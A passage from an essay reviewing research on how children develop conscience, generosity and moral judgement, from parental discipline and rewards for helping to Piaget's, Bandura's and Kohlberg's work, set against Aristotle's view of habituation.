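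*Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (Kochanska, 1997) followed 103 toddlers, of whom 99 returned at age four and 90 at five. Among children who had been fearful as toddlers, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four. Among those who had been fearless, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted conscience at both ages. The overall pattern was weaker at five.

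*Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) describes one task used to measure a young child's conscience. An experimenter shows the child an object that is special to her and asks the child to promise to be careful with it. She has rigged the object to fall apart in the child's hands. When it does, she expresses mild regret and waits for 60 seconds while a camera records whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologizes. She later returns with an intact copy and reassures the child. Fearful toddlers showed more guilt, and children whose mothers relied on power showed less. In other tasks, the children of forceful mothers also kept rules less well when alone, even after the researchers accounted for how defiant the children were.

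The part about fearless children has held up better than the part about fearful ones. Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007), in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, followed two new samples of 106 and 102 families. In both, a good relationship with the mother predicted better outcomes for relatively fearless children, while a good relationship with the father had no effect specific to them. For fearful children, the clearest finding was that fathers' use of power predicted poor outcomes. Temperament made a difference only when the researchers had measured both it and the parenting in the child's second year.

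Cornell and Frick, in *The Moderating Effects of Parenting Styles in the Association Between Behavioral Inhibition* (2007), reported a result that is harder to reconcile with Kochanska's theory, which predicts that pressure will backfire with uninhibited children. Teachers picked out the most inhibited and most uninhibited children in their classes, and 87 mothers described their own parenting and their children's feelings. Inhibited children showed plenty of guilt and empathy regardless of parenting style. Among uninhibited children, inconsistent discipline was associated with less guilt and empathy, while authoritarian parenting was associated with more guilt. Mothers supplied all the ratings, and a strict mother may be more likely to see guilt in a child who looks at the floor, so I'd trust observed behaviour more. Still, bold children may benefit from firm rules as well as affection.

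None of this evidence isolates the effect of explanation. Kochanska uses "gentle discipline" to mean mainly discipline with little force, which a mother could achieve by asking nicely, without giving reasons.

### Forty mothers' diaries

Robert Larzelere and colleagues compared explanation with punishment directly in a study published in 1996. For four weeks, 40 volunteer mothers kept a structured diary of their toddlers' fights and disobedience, noting what they did each time. The researchers then calculated how long it took for the same kind of misbehaviour to happen again. For fighting, the averages were:

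| Mother's response | Waking hours until the next fight |
|---|---|
| Punishment and reasoning | 20.0 |
| Punishment alone | 9.3 |
| Reasoning alone | 8.8 |
| Anything else | 9.4 |

Punishment here included time out as well as spanking. Reasoning alone did no better than the mix of other responses, which counts against the view that toddlers need only a good explanation. It counts less against Hoffman, who thought that an explanation needs some pressure behind it. The result also resembles Parke's, since reasons helped the boys in his experiment, where every boy heard the buzzer.

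However, the mothers chose how to respond. A calm mother with ten minutes to spare may be more likely to both punish and explain, and the next few hours may go better because she is calm. A 20-hour delay before the next misbehavior also doesn't show that a toddler has internalized a rule. The diaries can't show whether she refrained from hitting because it hurts others or because her mother was still watching her.

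In a 1998 paper, Larzelere's group argued that punishment makes later reasoning more effective. A behaviourist would again say that the reason works as a warning signal of punishment. On Hoffman's account, punishment gets the toddler to listen, and she then learns something about hitting from the reason. A mother could test these two explanations by giving a familiar kind of reason for a rule she has never enforced. If the words work only as a signal, a silly reason in the same voice should work as well as a good one.

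### Hearing the message and accepting it

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow thought that researchers were paying too much attention to disciplinary techniques and too little to what children made of them. In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (1994), they proposed that to internalize a parent's message, a child must first perceive it accurately and then accept it.

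Either step can fail. The girl may be screaming too loudly to hear that hitting hurts, or may think her father minds about the truck rather than the hitting. Clear, consistent messages help her understand, as does anything that shows he is serious, which may be what punishment contributed in the diaries. She may also understand him but disagree because her brother started it. She is more likely to accept the message if the discipline seems fair to her, if she cares what her father thinks, and if she doesn't feel forced to agree.

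This leaves a good deal to the child's judgement, and some evidence suggests that children exercise it. Horton (1999), in *Children's Perceptions of Discipline as a Function of Social Situation*, asked children from the second to the sixth grade about imaginary scenes of discipline. They considered it fairer and more appropriate for a parent to point out the effect on the other child than the effect on the parent. A conditioned child would have no obvious reason to draw that distinction, because both messages come from a displeased adult. However, these were schoolchildren, and the mechanical reading of habituation accepts that children of that age can reason.

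If acceptance matters, the same discipline should have different effects where it means something different. In 2005, Jennifer Lansford and colleagues compared families in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. Children whose mothers used more physical discipline were more aggressive and anxious, but the link was weaker where people regarded such discipline as normal. *Children's perceptions of maternal hostility as a mediator* summarizes a study of 349 young people in St Kitts, which found that physical discipline did part of its harm by making them feel rejected. The effects of gentler methods also vary. Yavuz and colleagues found that parents who expressed disappointment had more sympathetic children at six and eight, though not at four. They cite an earlier study across several cultures in which parents' expressions of disappointment were associated with more aggression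 and anxiety.

Physical discipline was less strongly associated with worse outcomes when it was seen as normal, but the association remained, so children can be worse off for being slapped even if they think it is something parents normally do.

### What causes what

All the family studies so far have the same weakness. Parents may explain things to children who listen and shout at children who don't. Larzelere's diaries show how easily this can mislead. Mothers who punished more often had toddlers who misbehaved more often, but the mothers' other responses correlated even more strongly with misbehaviour, because children who misbehave more get more of every kind of response.

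In *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of parent-child interaction* (1975), Hoffman argued that parents constrain children much more than children constrain parents, so internalization is more likely to result from discipline than to produce it. This underrates children's influence on their parents. In a 1986 experiment, Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney paired mothers with their own sons and with other women's sons. Some of the boys had conduct disorder, and these boys drew more demands and more negative reactions, even from mothers who had never met them.

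The influence between parent and child probably runs both ways. *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 survey of research on early conduct problems, describes coercive cycles in which they provoke each other. In the classic example, a mother gives in to stop a tantrum, which rewards the tantrum, and the quiet that follows rewards her for giving in. So conditioning accurately describes what happens in some homes, and it shapes the parents too. But the cycle depends on the relationship. In one study the survey cites, anger-prone toddlers received more forceful discipline and later had more conduct problems only where the attachment between parent and child was insecure.

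Genes could also explain part of the link between harsh discipline and aggression. A hot-tempered father may shout at his children and also pass his temper on to them genetically, making it look as though the shouting made them aggressive. In 2004, Sara Jaffee and colleagues examined 1,116 pairs of British twins and estimated that genetic differences between the children explained about a quarter of the variation in how much corporal punishment they received. The figure for maltreatment was only 7 per cent, so children seem to provoke ordinary smacking to some degree but have little influence on whether an adult injures them.

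Researchers have found several ways around the genetic problem. In a 2018 study of 227 pairs of identical twins, Rebecca Waller and colleagues found that the twin who was treated more harshly tended to be more aggressive and callous. The twins shared their genes and their home, so neither can explain the difference, but one twin may have become more difficult first, for some other reason, and been treated more harshly as a result. Comparisons of ordinary siblings provide weaker evidence, but they also control for much of what a family shares. *Child fear reactivity and sex as moderators* used this method with 151 mostly low-income African American families, and found that the link between a mother's negative parenting and later behaviour problems depended on how fearful the child was. This supports Kochanska's general point that temperament matters.

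Adoption studies separate the effects of genes and upbringing most cleanly. In a 2016 study, Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adoptive families. Toddlers whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour showed less guilt and concern for others, even though those mothers had not raised them. Praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother predicted more guilt and concern, and largely offset the inherited risk. Upbringing therefore seems to affect feelings that Hoffman considered central to conscience. But the parenting that helped here was positive reinforcement, and the researchers did not measure whether the mothers gave reasons.

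Trials of parenting programmes come closest to a proper experiment. Many recent ones target the parents first, and Sprenger, van Mourik and colleagues (2025) pool such trials in *Identifying Effective Components in Preventive Parenting Behaviour Change Interventions* to work out which components matter. The programme most relevant to Hoffman's theory is a Dutch one that films parents with their toddlers and coaches them, among other things, to explain the reasons for rules. Jantien van Zeijl and colleagues tested it in 2006 with 237 families whose children were already hard to manage. Mothers' discipline improved, but children's overactive behaviour fell only in families with more marital conflict or daily stress. In a British trial with 300 families, which Christine O'Farrelly and colleagues published in 2021, the same programme reduced behaviour problems by about a fifth of a standard deviation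 after five months.

These effects are modest, but random assignment means the children's temperaments and genes can't explain them. The coaches also taught parents to praise, to distract and to read their children's signals, so the trials can't show how much of the improvement came from giving reasons.

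## Rewarding and practising kindness

So far the girl with the toy truck has been learning what not to do, but Aristotle's claim is mainly about good acts. He says people become just by doing just acts, so presumably a child becomes generous by giving things away. Suppose her father wants her to give her brother turns with the truck. He could reward her with sweets, praise her, order her to share every afternoon, or let her decide. According to conditioning theory, sweets should make her share more, and when they stop, her sharing should gradually fall back to its old level. In several experiments, though, children who had received rewards ended up less willing to help or share than children who had never received any.

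### The overjustification effect

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known of these experiments in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children, aged three to five, who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Each child drew pictures for a visitor in a separate room. Some had agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon, others received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play. The children who had drawn for the promised certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had got nothing and 18 per cent for those who had been surprised.

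Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, a drop in willingness to do something for its own sake after receiving a reward for it. Lepper and his colleagues explained it with Bem's self-perception theory. A child who has drawn for a certificate concludes that she drew to get it, so she sees less point in drawing without one. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan thought instead that rewards make people feel controlled. In both accounts the child interprets the reward, which would explain why the same certificate for the same drawing had different effects on children who expected it and those who didn't.

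A behaviourist can attribute the result of Lepper's experiment to disappointment. In 1942, Leo Crespi reported that rats moved from a large food reward to a small one ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had the small one. In Lepper's experiment, only the children promised a certificate had learned to expect one for drawing, so only they had anything to miss. This is a good explanation when the test comes straight after the rewards stop, but it is less convincing for children who had received a single certificate, in another room, at least a week earlier.

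Researchers have argued for decades about how general the effect is. In 1999, Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner pooled 128 experiments and found that promised material rewards reduced later interest, more so in children than in college students. Praise increased the students' interest but had little effect on children's. Judy Cameron and colleagues replied in 2001 that rewards reduce interest only in particular conditions, chiefly when people already enjoy the task and the reward depends little on how well they perform. Rewards can increase interest in dull tasks. So whether sweets would make the girl less generous depends partly on whether she already likes sharing.

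### Toddlers who got a cube for helping

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested whether rewards undermine helping in children barely old enough to have learned from rewards for it. An experimenter sat at a desk, dropped a pen or a paper ball, and reached for it without success. A toddler could help by handing it back. In the reward group, the experimenter held out a toy cube while reaching and said, "For this, you get a cube." The cubes were appealing because they made a jingling sound when a child dropped them into a machine. In the praise group, the experimenter thanked the child by name and said the help was really nice. In the neutral group, she took the object and carried on working.

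After helping five times, each toddler had nine more chances to help, this time without cubes or thanks. To make helping less automatic, the researchers put a light-up musical toy in the far corner, and on most trials the children had to leave it in order to help. The neutral group helped on 89 per cent of trials, the praise group on 81 per cent and the reward group on 53 per cent. The reward group differed reliably from the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other.

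This striking result comes from 36 children, 12 in each group. Of these, 34 still helped at least once, so rewards did not turn helpful toddlers into unhelpful ones, though both of the children who stopped altogether had received cubes. The result applies only to toddlers who were already keen to help. Another 18 never reached the second phase because they clung to a parent, never helped or helped too seldom. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might benefit children with little inclination to help.

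They also doubt that a 20-month-old infers her motives from her own actions, as self-perception theory suggests, and think she may instead come to see handing over the pen as a way to get cubes. The disappointment explanation is stronger here than for drawing, because the test came immediately after the child had received five cubes in a row.

Direct replications are scarce. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. Zapata considers this consistent with the original. This is a weak test, though, because the original effect was on how often children helped, and four-year-olds may find picking up a pen too easy to refuse.

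### Gifts for sharing

In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) studied whether children would give away something they would rather keep, a bigger sacrifice than the few seconds a toddler spends picking up a pen. In two studies of 48 children each, a child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, which they fed to their "marble monsters". The machine gave three marbles to the child and one to the puppet. Most children gave the puppet one of theirs, and then received a small gift, praise or a neutral response. After three rounds, the gifts and praise stopped.

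In the first study, the children who had received gifts shared fewer marbles than the others. When an adult handed out dice just as unevenly, none of them shared, though few children in the other groups did. The children who had received gifts also gave the puppet fewer stickers from a set of six. But the puppet had given them the gifts and then announced that there would be no more, so they may have been retaliating for its stinginess.

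In the second study, the experimenter gave the gifts and the puppet was not involved. The effect on marbles was weaker and no longer significant (p = .075), while the effect on dice remained. Children in all groups gave away about the same number of stickers, but those who had received gifts needed more hints and requests first. When Ulber and colleagues combined the two studies, the effects on marbles and dice were clear.

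One detail from Ulber and colleagues' pilot work supports the behaviourist. Children who weren't sure whether another gift was coming waited, even after several rounds without one. The researchers therefore made it obvious that the gifts had ended, but some of the toddlers with the cubes may have been waiting in the same way. Waiting less easily explains why the effect spread to dice, which no one had ever rewarded the children for sharing.

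Rewards can increase helping while they are on offer. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. The review attributes the difference from the toddler studies to whether children heard about the reward beforehand. That can't be right, because the toddlers saw the cube before they helped. A more likely explanation is that Guttmann measured helping while the reward was still on offer, and the other experimenters measured it afterwards.

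The effect of rewards also seems to depend on what a child is used to. In 1989, Richard Fabes and colleagues found that rewards reduced later helping in schoolchildren, mainly in those whose mothers approved of using rewards. In *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK*, Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and colleagues cite a study in which mothers' use of material rewards was associated with less helping among 18-month-olds in Münster but not in Delhi. Presumably children in some families see a sweet as payment for helping, while those in others see it as a treat.

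### Where the willingness comes from

If rewards can make toddlers less willing to help, they must already have been willing. Warneken and Tomasello think this willingness is part of human nature, because children help strangers from about 14 months, when adults have had little time to train them. *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2013) reports two later studies in which 24-month-olds helped an unfamiliar adult about as much whether or not a parent was present or urging them on. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers also help regardless of whether anyone is watching, unlike preschoolers and adults.

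Young children also seem to enjoy giving. In *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children*, toddlers under two looked happier when they gave treats to a puppet than when they received treats, and happiest when the treat came from their own bowl. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* that giving to someone else made toddlers happier than watching someone share or giving to themselves. These findings support Burnyeat's account of the learner, because apparently some children like sharing once they have started, even when they have to give up a treat.

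Audun Dahl and others think this overlooks what adults do at home. By the age of 14 months, a child has often handed things to people who responded with delight. Scaffolding is adult encouragement, instruction or praise that helps a child do what she could not yet do, or would not do, alone, and Dahl thinks it shapes helping from the start. Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)* describes an experiment that Dahl and his colleagues published in 2017. An adult pointed out to some infants that someone had dropped something and couldn't reach it, asked whether they wanted to help, and responded warmly if they did. Among infants aged 12 to 15 months, those who were encouraged helped about twice as often as those who weren't, and they continued to help more after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference among infants aged 15 to 18 months, perhaps because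 they already knew how to help.

The encouragement included warm feedback, which could have conditioned the infant by reinforcing the act. It also included information about what the other person needed ("she can't reach it"), much as Hoffman thought parents should point to a victim's distress. To find out which one worked, researchers could give some infants only the feedback and others only the information.

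*Scaffolding the emergence of infant helping* (2021) studied even younger children, 83 infants aged six to nine months. An experimenter visited them at home once a week, up to ten times, and gave them chances to help. According to a description of what appears to be the same project on Grantome, a database of research grants, half the infants were to receive encouragement and praise and the other half none. Those who received it helped more, though the effect was small. Because the infants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that adults can influence helping as it emerges. It doesn't show that infants would never help without encouragement, and families may have encouraged infants in the comparison group between visits.

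### Explaining and insisting

Mothers differ in how they ask for help. In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) studied 273 infants in northern England, a Ugandan city and a Ugandan farming district. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother sat on a playmat with her infant and had three minutes to get the infant to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve in a box, without touching anything herself. Observers scored her from 0 to 3 on how serious and insistent she was (the assertive score) and on how much she asked, pleaded and gave reasons, such as "bring the cup so we can drink" (the deliberate score). At 16 months and again at 22 months, an experimenter dropped cups and a bottle in front of the infants, and never thanked them for help.

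Infants with more assertive mothers put more objects in the box and, without being asked, handed more dropped objects to the experimenter. Each extra point on the assertive scale was associated with about one and a half times the odds of helping the experimenter. This held across all three places and at both ages. Deliberate scaffolding was common only in Britain, where it predicted neither kind of helping.

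This is only weak evidence against the intelligent reading of Aristotle, on which reasons should help. A 16-month-old can barely follow "so we can drink", and nearly every British mother did some asking or explaining, so the study could compare only more of it with less. An earlier study in Münster found that children aged 18 to 30 months helped more when their mothers asked and explained more. Insisting also isn't the same as rewarding. A mother who takes helping seriously probably gives her child more practice at it. Or the influence may run from child to mother, because it is easier to insist when a child usually does as she is told. The study was correlational, and Vreden and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance.

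The Ugandan results are hard to explain if rewards create helpfulness. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues followed 43 infants in York and 39 in the same rural Ugandan district. The mothers in York reported using a wider range of techniques to encourage helping, yet the Ugandan infants were more likely to help at 18 months. The Ugandan mothers had a greater expectation that a child would help, and perhaps they simply let infants join in with real work.

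*How, not whether* (2018) argues that researchers should ask how other people contribute to early helping, not whether they do. That seems right, given that encouragement worked at 13 months but made no difference a few months later. The argument also fits how helping changes as children grow up. *Cultural variation in the early development of initiative in children's prosocial helping* reports interviews with 64 mothers in the United States, from either Mexican-heritage or middle-class European American families. Most two- and three-year-olds in both groups helped without being asked. Other research, which the interviews broadly support, suggests that children keep volunteering in some communities but start to resist housework in others, so even an untaught inclination to help may need practice to last.

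### Giving away a sticker

Chernyak and Kushnir (2013) tested whether acting generously makes three- and four-year-olds more generous, which none of the studies above did. An experimenter introduced a puppet called Doggie, said he was very sad, and gave each child a task involving a sticker. Two later experiments varied the procedure.

| Group | The child's first decision | What most children did |
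|---|---|---|
| Costly choice | Keep a star sticker or give it to Doggie | 19 of 24 gave it |
| Noncostly choice | Give the sticker to Doggie or have the experimenter put it away | 23 of 24 gave it |
| No choice | None: the child had to give Doggie the sticker | 23 of 24 gave it |
| Costly choice, no puppet | Play with the sticker now or save it to take home | 23 of 24 saved it |
| Toy frog | Keep a colourful frog or give it to Doggie | 21 of 24 gave it |
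| Torn paper | Keep a scrap of paper or give it to Doggie | 24 of 24 gave it |

The experimenter then brought out Ellie, another sad puppet, and gave the child three new stickers to keep or share. Because three stickers don't divide evenly, the child had to favour either herself or Ellie. Of the children who had chosen to give Doggie a star sticker they could have kept, 74 per cent gave Ellie most of the new ones. That was significantly more than in any of the other three groups that started with a star sticker. Giving away the frog had a similar effect, but giving away the scrap of paper had less effect.

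Conditioning doesn't explain this pattern. The experimenter said "Good job!" to every child in the first experiment, so the children who chose to give earned no extra praise. They also hadn't just formed a habit of handing things over, because the children with the torn paper had handed something over too. The frog also rules out the possibility that they had decided they didn't like stickers.

Chernyak and Kushnir emphasize choice, but choice alone did very little. Children who could either give the sticker away or see it put away were no more generous afterwards than children who had simply followed instructions. Loss alone wasn't enough either, as the experimenter had told the no-choice children that they might get to keep the sticker before telling them to give it up. Children became more generous when they gave up something they wanted and could have kept. Those who resisted a toy under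 a mild threat had similarly made a sacrifice without much outside pressure to explain it.

The main comparison left out children who kept the sticker or the frog, which could have made the costly-choice groups look more generous than they were. The results were nearly identical when Chernyak and Kushnir included those children. A more serious limitation is that the same experimenter ran the second test minutes after the first. In 2017, Diotima Rapp and colleagues ran a related experiment in which some children could choose whether to help and others had to help. Having a choice made five-year-olds more willing to help an absent child later, but made no difference to three-year-olds.

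The no-choice group is the most interesting for a parent who makes a child share. Those children were no more generous to Ellie than the children who had only saved a sticker for themselves, so being made to give once seems to have taught them nothing. But with 24 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and Aristotle never suggested that one act would be enough.

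### Praising the act or the child

Chernyak and Kushnir suspect that a child who has given up a sticker infers that she likes to share, or at least that she can. They doubt that she concludes she is a generous person, because children under about seven tend not to think of themselves as having lasting traits.

Joan Grusec and Erica Redler compared praising a child's character with praising the child's act. In their experiments, published in 1980, children won marbles in a game and, with some prompting, gave a share to poor children. The experimenter told some that this was a nice thing to do, and told others that they must be the kind of people who like to help. Ulber and colleagues, who summarize the work, report that both kinds of praise increased later donations compared with no praise. When the children later had other ways of being kind, those of about eight were more generous if they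 had been praised for their character than if they had been praised for the act. By ten the two kinds of praise worked equally well, and at five neither had much effect on these other kinds of generosity.

Younger children may be more sensitive to labels than this suggests. In 2014, Christopher Bryan and colleagues found that children aged three to six helped more when an adult invited them to "be a helper" than when the adult invited them "to help". But in 2020, Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds who had heard about being helpers were more easily discouraged when their attempts to help went wrong than those who had heard about helping. If a child thinks of helping as part of who she is, she may conclude something unpleasant about herself when she tries to help and spills the milk.

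Labels also seem to work badly when the child knows she was following orders. In a 1978 experiment by Grusec and colleagues, children donated some of their winnings either after watching an adult do so or because an adult told them to. Among the children who had watched an adult, those told afterwards that they must enjoy helping gave more later than those told that they had done what was expected. The explanation made no difference to the children who had been told to donate.

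### Putting children to work

Ervin Staub thought that children learn to help by helping, and he gave them much more practice than a single sticker allows. In a 1971 experiment, pairs of kindergarten children acted out scenes in which one needed help and the other gave it, then swapped parts. Later they heard what sounded like a child in distress in the next room, and had a chance to share sweets. Girls who had practised were more likely to help the distressed child, and boys who had practised shared more. Some of these effects lasted for a week. Explaining to children how their help would benefit others had little effect, which again suggests that young children don't learn much from explanations alone.

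The acting involved more than repetition, however, because a child who has just played the one who falls over knows something about why help is needed. Staub later had older children make toys for children in hospital or teach younger children. Some became more helpful afterwards, but the results varied with the child's sex and the task, so it is hard to say that practice itself was responsible.

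The best evidence about long practice under orders comes from households. In 1973, Carol Ember described Luo boys in Kenya whose mothers assigned them work that normally went to girls, often because there was no older sister at home to do it. Boys who did a lot of this work, especially inside the house, were less aggressive and less self-centred than other boys, even when they weren't working. Mothers may have picked their gentler sons, but this explanation is less likely because the choice often depended on whether there was an older sister. In 1996, Grusec, Goodnow and Lorenzo Cohen found that older children and teenagers who routinely did housework that benefited the family showed more concern for others at home. Housework that they did only when asked, or that benefited only themselves, had no such association.

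### Repetition, choice or self-image

On the mechanical reading, repetition by itself makes a child generous, so a father could require his daughter to share every afternoon, reward her for it, and expect generosity to follow. The experiments give this little support. Toddlers who were rewarded for helping five times became less helpful than those who helped five times without a reward, and making children give once had no measurable effect. Still, the longest experiment here lasted about ten weeks, and Aristotle was thinking of years. Ember's study of boys suggests that years of compulsory work can change a child. But looking after a baby takes many small judgements about why he is crying and what might stop him, so it isn't the kind of practice that the mechanical reading describes.

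Choice suits the intelligent reading better, since Sherman thinks a learner has to practise choosing from the beginning. Chernyak and Kushnir's experiment is about as close as anyone has come to testing this, and the children who chose did better. But it doesn't show that they gave because Ellie was sad. A new version could tell some children that Ellie has cheered up and has a drawer full of stickers. These children should keep their stickers if practice had made them more attentive to sadness, but continue giving if it had only made them keener to give.

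Self-image is a little awkward for both readings. A girl who shares because she sees herself as a sharer has a motive of her own, which remains when her father leaves the room, but she is thinking about herself. Harley's version of the mechanical reading, in which the learner wants honour and fears shame, predicts something like this, and also that praise of character will work well. Aristotle would presumably regard it as a stage on the way, since his generous person gives because giving is noble. Self-image can't be the whole explanation, because toddlers of 20 months help readily and react badly to material rewards, long before they are likely to have any view of what sort of people they are.

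Both readings assume that practice has to make a child good, but the experiments keep finding toddlers who are helpful before they have had much practice. Book II doesn't account for such children, but in Book VI Aristotle says that people can have something like justice or courage from birth, and that even children and animals have it. He calls this natural virtue, and compares someone who has it without understanding to a strong man who cannot see and falls harder because of his strength. Dahl makes a similar point in Science News when he asks whether one should help a bank robber. A 14-month-old who hands over anything that anybody drops would probably help one. By the age of three, children are more careful. In experiments that Amrisha Vaish and colleagues published in 2010, they were less willing to help an adult who had harmed someone, or had only tried to.

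## Whether moral judgement is copied or develops in stages

If three-year-olds hold even a failed attempt at harm against an adult, they seem to care about what people intend. Piaget, however, concluded in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* that until about seven or eight, children judge an act mainly by the damage it does. He thought they learn to consider intentions by cooperating and arguing with other children, and that adults can't simply teach them to do it. In the 1960s Bandura set out to show that adults can, while Kohlberg was developing Piaget's theory into a sequence of six stages.

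### Fifteen cups and one cup

Piaget told Swiss children pairs of short stories. In the best-known pair, John is called to dinner and opens the dining-room door, knocking over a tray of fifteen cups he couldn't have known was there. Henry climbs on a chair to get some jam while his mother is out, and knocks over one cup. Piaget asked which boy was naughtier, and why. Younger children tended to choose John because he had broken more cups, while older children chose Henry because he was doing something he shouldn't.

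Piaget called judgements by damage "objective" and judgements by intention "subjective". He thought objective judgements belonged to a heteronomous morality, in which children treat rules as fixed by authority and expect wrongdoers to have accidents as punishment. In the autonomous morality that follows, children see rules as agreements that people can change, as older boys did when they played marbles. Utech (1971) explains in *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments* that Piaget held adults largely responsible for the earlier outlook. A parent who forbids a child to touch the china doesn't much care whether the child means well. A behaviourist could agree with this part of the theory.

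The stories aren't a very good test of whether young children understand intentions. John meant better than Henry but did more damage, so a child who cares about both has to decide which matters more. Daniel Gutkin avoided this problem by writing some stories in which only the damage differed and others in which only the intentions did. In the original stories, neither boy broke anything on purpose, and the child also has to remember what each boy was trying to do, which is harder than remembering fifteen broken cups. According to Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, preschoolers are more likely to recognize bad intentions when researchers make them obvious, for example by showing a filmed drama. Still, studies in many countries confirm that children give intentions more weight as they grow older. Piaget seems to have been right about the direction of the change but to have underestimated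 how much young children understand.

### Changing children's answers

In 1963, Bandura and Frederick McDonald tried to change these judgements by example. They used twelve pairs of stories to find 36 children who mostly judged by damage and 48 who mostly judged by intention. An experimenter then took turns reading new stories to the child and to a woman who consistently gave the opposite kind of answer to the child's usual one. The experimenter praised the woman's answers, and praised some of the children when they agreed with her. Another group did not hear the woman, but was praised for giving the kind of answer they usually avoided. Straight afterwards, a different experimenter took each child to another room and read more stories without the woman there.

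Children who had heard the model moved towards her way of judging, whichever way that was, and praising them made no difference to this. Bandura thought the result refuted Piaget's theory, under which children shouldn't go back to judging by damage after a few minutes with an adult. But the experiment isn't good evidence for operant conditioning either, because praise without a model had no significant effect. Praise had little chance to work, though, since only about a fifth of the children's answers were initially of the kind the experimenter wanted, and he couldn't praise an answer that a child didn't give.

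Philip Cowan and colleagues objected in 1969 that the final test had come too soon, and that Bandura and McDonald had recorded only which boy the child named, not the child's reasons. Turiel, then working in Kohlberg's tradition, suspected that the children were just going along with the adult. Cowan's group repeated the experiment, analysed the children's reasons as well, and waited two weeks before testing some of them. The model still changed the children's judgements in both directions. Cowan's group thought that children moved more easily towards judging by intentions than away from it, but Bandura replied that they had inferred this from a graph without testing it statistically.

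Utech tested this with 100 children aged six to ten. At the start, half judged mostly by damage, going by intention in an average of only 1.8 of ten stories, while the other half went by intention in 8.5. Eighty of the children then heard a model give the opposite kind of answer to their own. The model either explained her choices or didn't, and the experimenter either approved of them or didn't. About three weeks later, both groups had shifted, but the children who had first judged by damage had shifted more. Approval again added nothing. The model's explanations helped move children towards intentions but not towards damage, as one would expect if children were considering whether the reasons were good. However, this finding about explanations comes from a separate comparison among the children who had first judged by damage. In the overall analysis, the four ways of presenting the model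 did not differ reliably.

Schleifer took children aged three to six who rarely considered intentions and taught them to attend to intentions and ignore irrelevant damage. The effect lasted and carried over to a new experimenter and different materials. This is hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that such a change takes years of dealing with other children.

Bandura also argued that stages were unnecessary because most children gave mixed answers. He thought they had learned that damage matters in some situations and intentions in others. Schleifer's results do not fit this well. Of 29 six-year-olds, 22 judged by damage in at least seven of eight pairs of stories, six judged by intention in all eight, and only one gave mixed answers.

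Turiel's own experiment, published in 1966, used Kohlberg's more detailed stages. He gave 44 boys of about twelve and thirteen a series of moral dilemmas to find out how they usually reasoned. Most of them then acted out further dilemmas in which they asked the experimenter for advice. The experimenter argued both sides, so that he wasn't teaching them which answer to choose. His arguments came from one stage below the boy's own, one above or two above. A week later, the boys who had heard arguments from the next stage up had adopted more of the reasoning they heard than the other boys. If children simply copy adults, an argument two stages up should be as easy to adopt as an argument one stage up. But the changes were slight, and a boy may have failed to repeat the most advanced arguments because he couldn't follow them.

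Together, these experiments show that an adult's example can change children's judgements for at least a few weeks, but not that the children were conditioned. Seven-year-olds who repeatedly hear a sensible woman say that John was naughtier may reasonably wonder whether they have misunderstood the question. Treating an adult's opinion as evidence involves some thought, even if the adult is wrong.

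### Kohlberg's dilemmas

Kohlberg began his research in the 1950s with 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. He gave them problems in which every answer was open to objection. In the most famous, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what the radium in it cost him. Heinz can raise only half the money, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done it.

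The answers below are adapted from Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities allow it | No, stealing is bad and he'll be punished |
| 2. Exchange | It serves one's interests or is a fair deal | Yes, he may need her to look after the children |
| 3. Good relationships | A good person would do it | Yes, he loves her and the druggist is greedy |
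| 4. Social order | It upholds the laws everyone depends on | No, if everyone stole for a good reason there would be chaos |
| 5. Social contract and rights | It respects rights that any society should protect | Yes, her right to live comes before property, but he should expect a light punishment |
| 6. Universal principles | Everyone affected could accept it, whichever position they were in | Yes, even the druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife |

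Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the next two conventional and the last two postconventional. Preconventional children speak as individuals dealing with powerful adults or with each other. At the conventional level, people speak as members of a family or a society, and at the postconventional level they ask whether their society's rules are good.

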